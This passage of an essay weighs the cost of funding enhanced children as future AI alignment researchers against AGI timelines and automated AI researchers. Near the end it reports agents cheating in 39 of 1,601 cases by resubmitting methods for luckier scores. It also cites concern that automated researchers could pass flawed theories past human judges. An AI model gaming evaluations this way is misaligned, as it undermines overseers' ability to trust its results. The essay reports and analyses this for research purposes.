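| Developing the method costs $200 million | $0.7 billion | 15 | $47M |
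| Parents pay for the procedure | $1 billion | 15 | $67M |
| 100,000 children | $6 billion | 150 | $40M |
| 10% chance of working | $1.5 billion | 3 | $500M |
| 5% chance of being in time | $1.5 billion | 2.5 | $600M |
| 10% become suitable researchers | $1.5 billion | 150 | $10M |
| 0.1% become suitable researchers | $1.5 billion | 1.5 | $1 billion |
| 0.015% become suitable researchers | $1.5 billion | 0.2 | $6.7 billion |
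| $200 million method, 100,000 children, parents pay | $0.2 billion | 150 | $1.3M |

The result depends most on who pays for the children and how many of them choose alignment. If the funder pays, each child costs $50,000 and has a 0.15% chance of becoming a suitable researcher in time, so the cost can't fall below $33 million per researcher, however many children there are. If parents pay, each additional child costs the funder nothing. In the most favourable row of the table, the funder helps start an industry that families then want for their own reasons, which is close to what Benson-Tilsen proposes.

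The example overstates the cost in one respect, since a sensible funder wouldn't pay for the children if the method failed. Accounting for this lowers the expected total to $1.25 billion and the cost per researcher to $83 million. But it also ignores what the money could earn in the meantime. At a return of 5% a year, $1.5 billion grows to about $5 billion in 25 years, enough to train more than 6,000 additional researchers even at the higher price of $800,000 each.

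### When more talent would lower the price

Company pay makes recruiting more expensive now, but companies could also bid for enhanced people, and Benson-Tilsen concedes that the companies training the largest models may be especially good at recruiting them. A funder that had spent $100 million to create a researcher would then also have to compete with a company's offer, whereas recruiting someone who already exists costs only the pay.

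High pay for researchers is therefore a weak reason to create new talent. Enhanced people might accept a larger pay cut than today's researchers to work on alignment, but a higher IQ doesn't guarantee that, and it would be wrong for parents or funders to pressure them into a particular career.

Company pay matters more if enough new people arrive to lower it. Mealha thought perhaps a few hundred people could build frontier AI at scale. If 300 people earn $75 million each, the supply elasticity is 0.25 as in the earlier example, and companies and funders keep their total spending on pay constant, then adding 100 equally able people lowers pay by 21%, to about $60 million. Adding 3,000 lowers it by 85%, to about $11 million. A programme that produces an average of 15 alignment researchers would hardly change pay.

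Spending might not stay constant, either. More top researchers could start more companies and attract more investment, and companies that believe they are in a race might hire all of them. Pay falls only if the supply of talent grows faster than demand. Training can lower pay for ordinary alignment researchers in the same way within a few years.

### Twenty years or more

A strong method might take 5 to 10 years to develop, and the children would need another 20 to 25 years before they could contribute much. Benson-Tilsen concedes in the 2026 *FAQ* that reprogenetics is "almost totally useless" if AGI arrives within 15 years. The example's 30% chance of being in time therefore depends mostly on a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

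If AGI has the same chance *h* of arriving each year, the chance that it hasn't arrived after *t* years is

(1 − *h*)^*t*.

If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, a rate Benson-Tilsen uses as an illustration, it will more likely than not arrive within 14 years, and the chance that it takes longer than 30 years is 21%.

| Yearly chance of AGI | Chance of none within 30 years | Cost per researcher in the example |
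|---|---|---|
| 2% | 55% | $55M |
| 5% | 21% | $140M |
| 10% | 4% | $710M |
| 20% | 0.1% | $24 billion |

Many people who follow AI would think even the first two rows take too long. One reader of *HIA and X-risk part 2* expected AGI in 5 to 20 years, which they called definitely longer than Sam Altman's and Dario Amodei's forecasts. On that forecast, the children would arrive after AGI, though some might arrive before AI far exceeds human ability.

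Benson-Tilsen thinks such forecasts are too confident. He argues that AI systems got most of their abilities by copying what people had written, need far more examples than people do to learn something, and are poor at inventing good new concepts. He also expects AI to speed up programming more than work on the ideas behind AGI. A reader replied that models also learn by trial and error, which can teach them skills that nobody demonstrated, and expected the models of 2031 to be able to start designing their own training tasks. The reader's argument is stronger, because people are no longer the only ones who invent new methods, and AI systems that began by copying can progress beyond it.

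His other reply doesn't need long timelines to be likely. Suppose that enhancement would end the danger when it arrives, and that funding brings it forward from year 50 to year 40. The funding then prevents a catastrophe if AGI would have come in between. At 5% a year the chance of that is

0.95^40 − 0.95^50 ≈ 5%,

and at 10% a year it is still about 1%. A one-point cut in the risk of human extinction would be worth many billions of dollars. But the calculation assumes that enhanced people are certain to succeed. If they have a one in ten chance, the benefit falls to 0.5 and 0.1 points, and the funding also has to bring the technology forward by a full decade.

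Benson-Tilsen also wants a pause in AGI development and thinks enhancement would give humanity something to do with the extra time, which is the best argument for enhancement. Without a pause, a funder who takes current AI progress seriously should put the chance that enhancement arrives in time well below 30%. With a pause lasting decades, the chance could be much higher, so spending money to make such a pause more likely may do more for enhancement than spending it on stem cell research.

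### AI systems as alignment researchers

Funders may not need to wait for children or trainees. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and flattery. For each behaviour, five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, checked its score on several tests and tried again. A method earned credit only if it improved the model on every test.

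The best methods reduced all ten failures and also worked on larger models and on tests the agents had never seen. For comparison, Chen and colleagues gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose a method. They collected human ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

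An agent costs about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours therefore cost about $128, excluding the cost of training the models, while one researcher working for eight hours cost $1,200. At $150 an hour, a 2,000-hour working year costs $300,000, close to the bottom of METR's range. A funder could run eight agents around the clock for a year with that money.

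The comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues also say that researchers at the leading companies might have done better. Still, people can't try 150 methods in two days, so the agents' advantage is partly real.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours working on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It raised that model's alignment score to 65%, close to the 72% the released version reached after Anthropic's full alignment training. When Chen and colleagues had an AI judge reject unoriginal proposals, the agents also produced winning methods that the judge rated as more novel than the human ideas. This is evidence against Benson-Tilsen's claim that AI systems are poor at new concepts, though the methods solved a defined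 problem and didn't offer new ways to think about alignment.

The agents worked on failures that existing tests could measure. They cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try for a luckier score. Monitors can catch this when it is clear what a good result looks like. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated researchers can be dangerous where people have to judge the results, because flawed judgement lets errors through. An agent that proposed a wrong theory of how to control a superintelligent system would be much harder to catch than one that resubmitted its method.

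AI systems are also worse than people at choosing what to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two safety research proposals was better and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher, and most models did about as well as chance. The test is small, and the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals. So the 77% figure is for clear cases and doesn't show that the researchers were right.

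*IdeaTaste* (2026), a larger test with similar results, had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature available in 2025 and compared them with papers that people published in 2026. The proposals covered many of the same topics as the papers but rarely contained the same concrete plans. Experts rated both without knowing which were which, and the AI proposals trailed the human papers most on expected success. The experts gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper.

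Together these results suggest that AI will lower the price of some human skills and raise the price of others. Suppose a laboratory chooses between two projects 100 times a year, and the better one is worth $100,000 more each time. Someone who chooses correctly 77% of the time is worth $1.7 million a year more than a model that is right 60% of the time. If cheap agents let the laboratory run ten times as many projects, that difference grows to $17 million. But someone who mainly runs well-defined experiments has to compete with an agent that costs $4 an hour.

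A safety funder may therefore have to pay more for senior researchers over the next few years, and should train people to judge research as well as to run experiments. It should be wary of long, expensive contracts, because the $17 million disappears once a model judges research as well as the person does. If a strong method takes until 2035 to develop, the resulting children would reach their mid-twenties around 2060. Creating them to be researchers would be worthwhile only if the best people were still better than AI at something important then.
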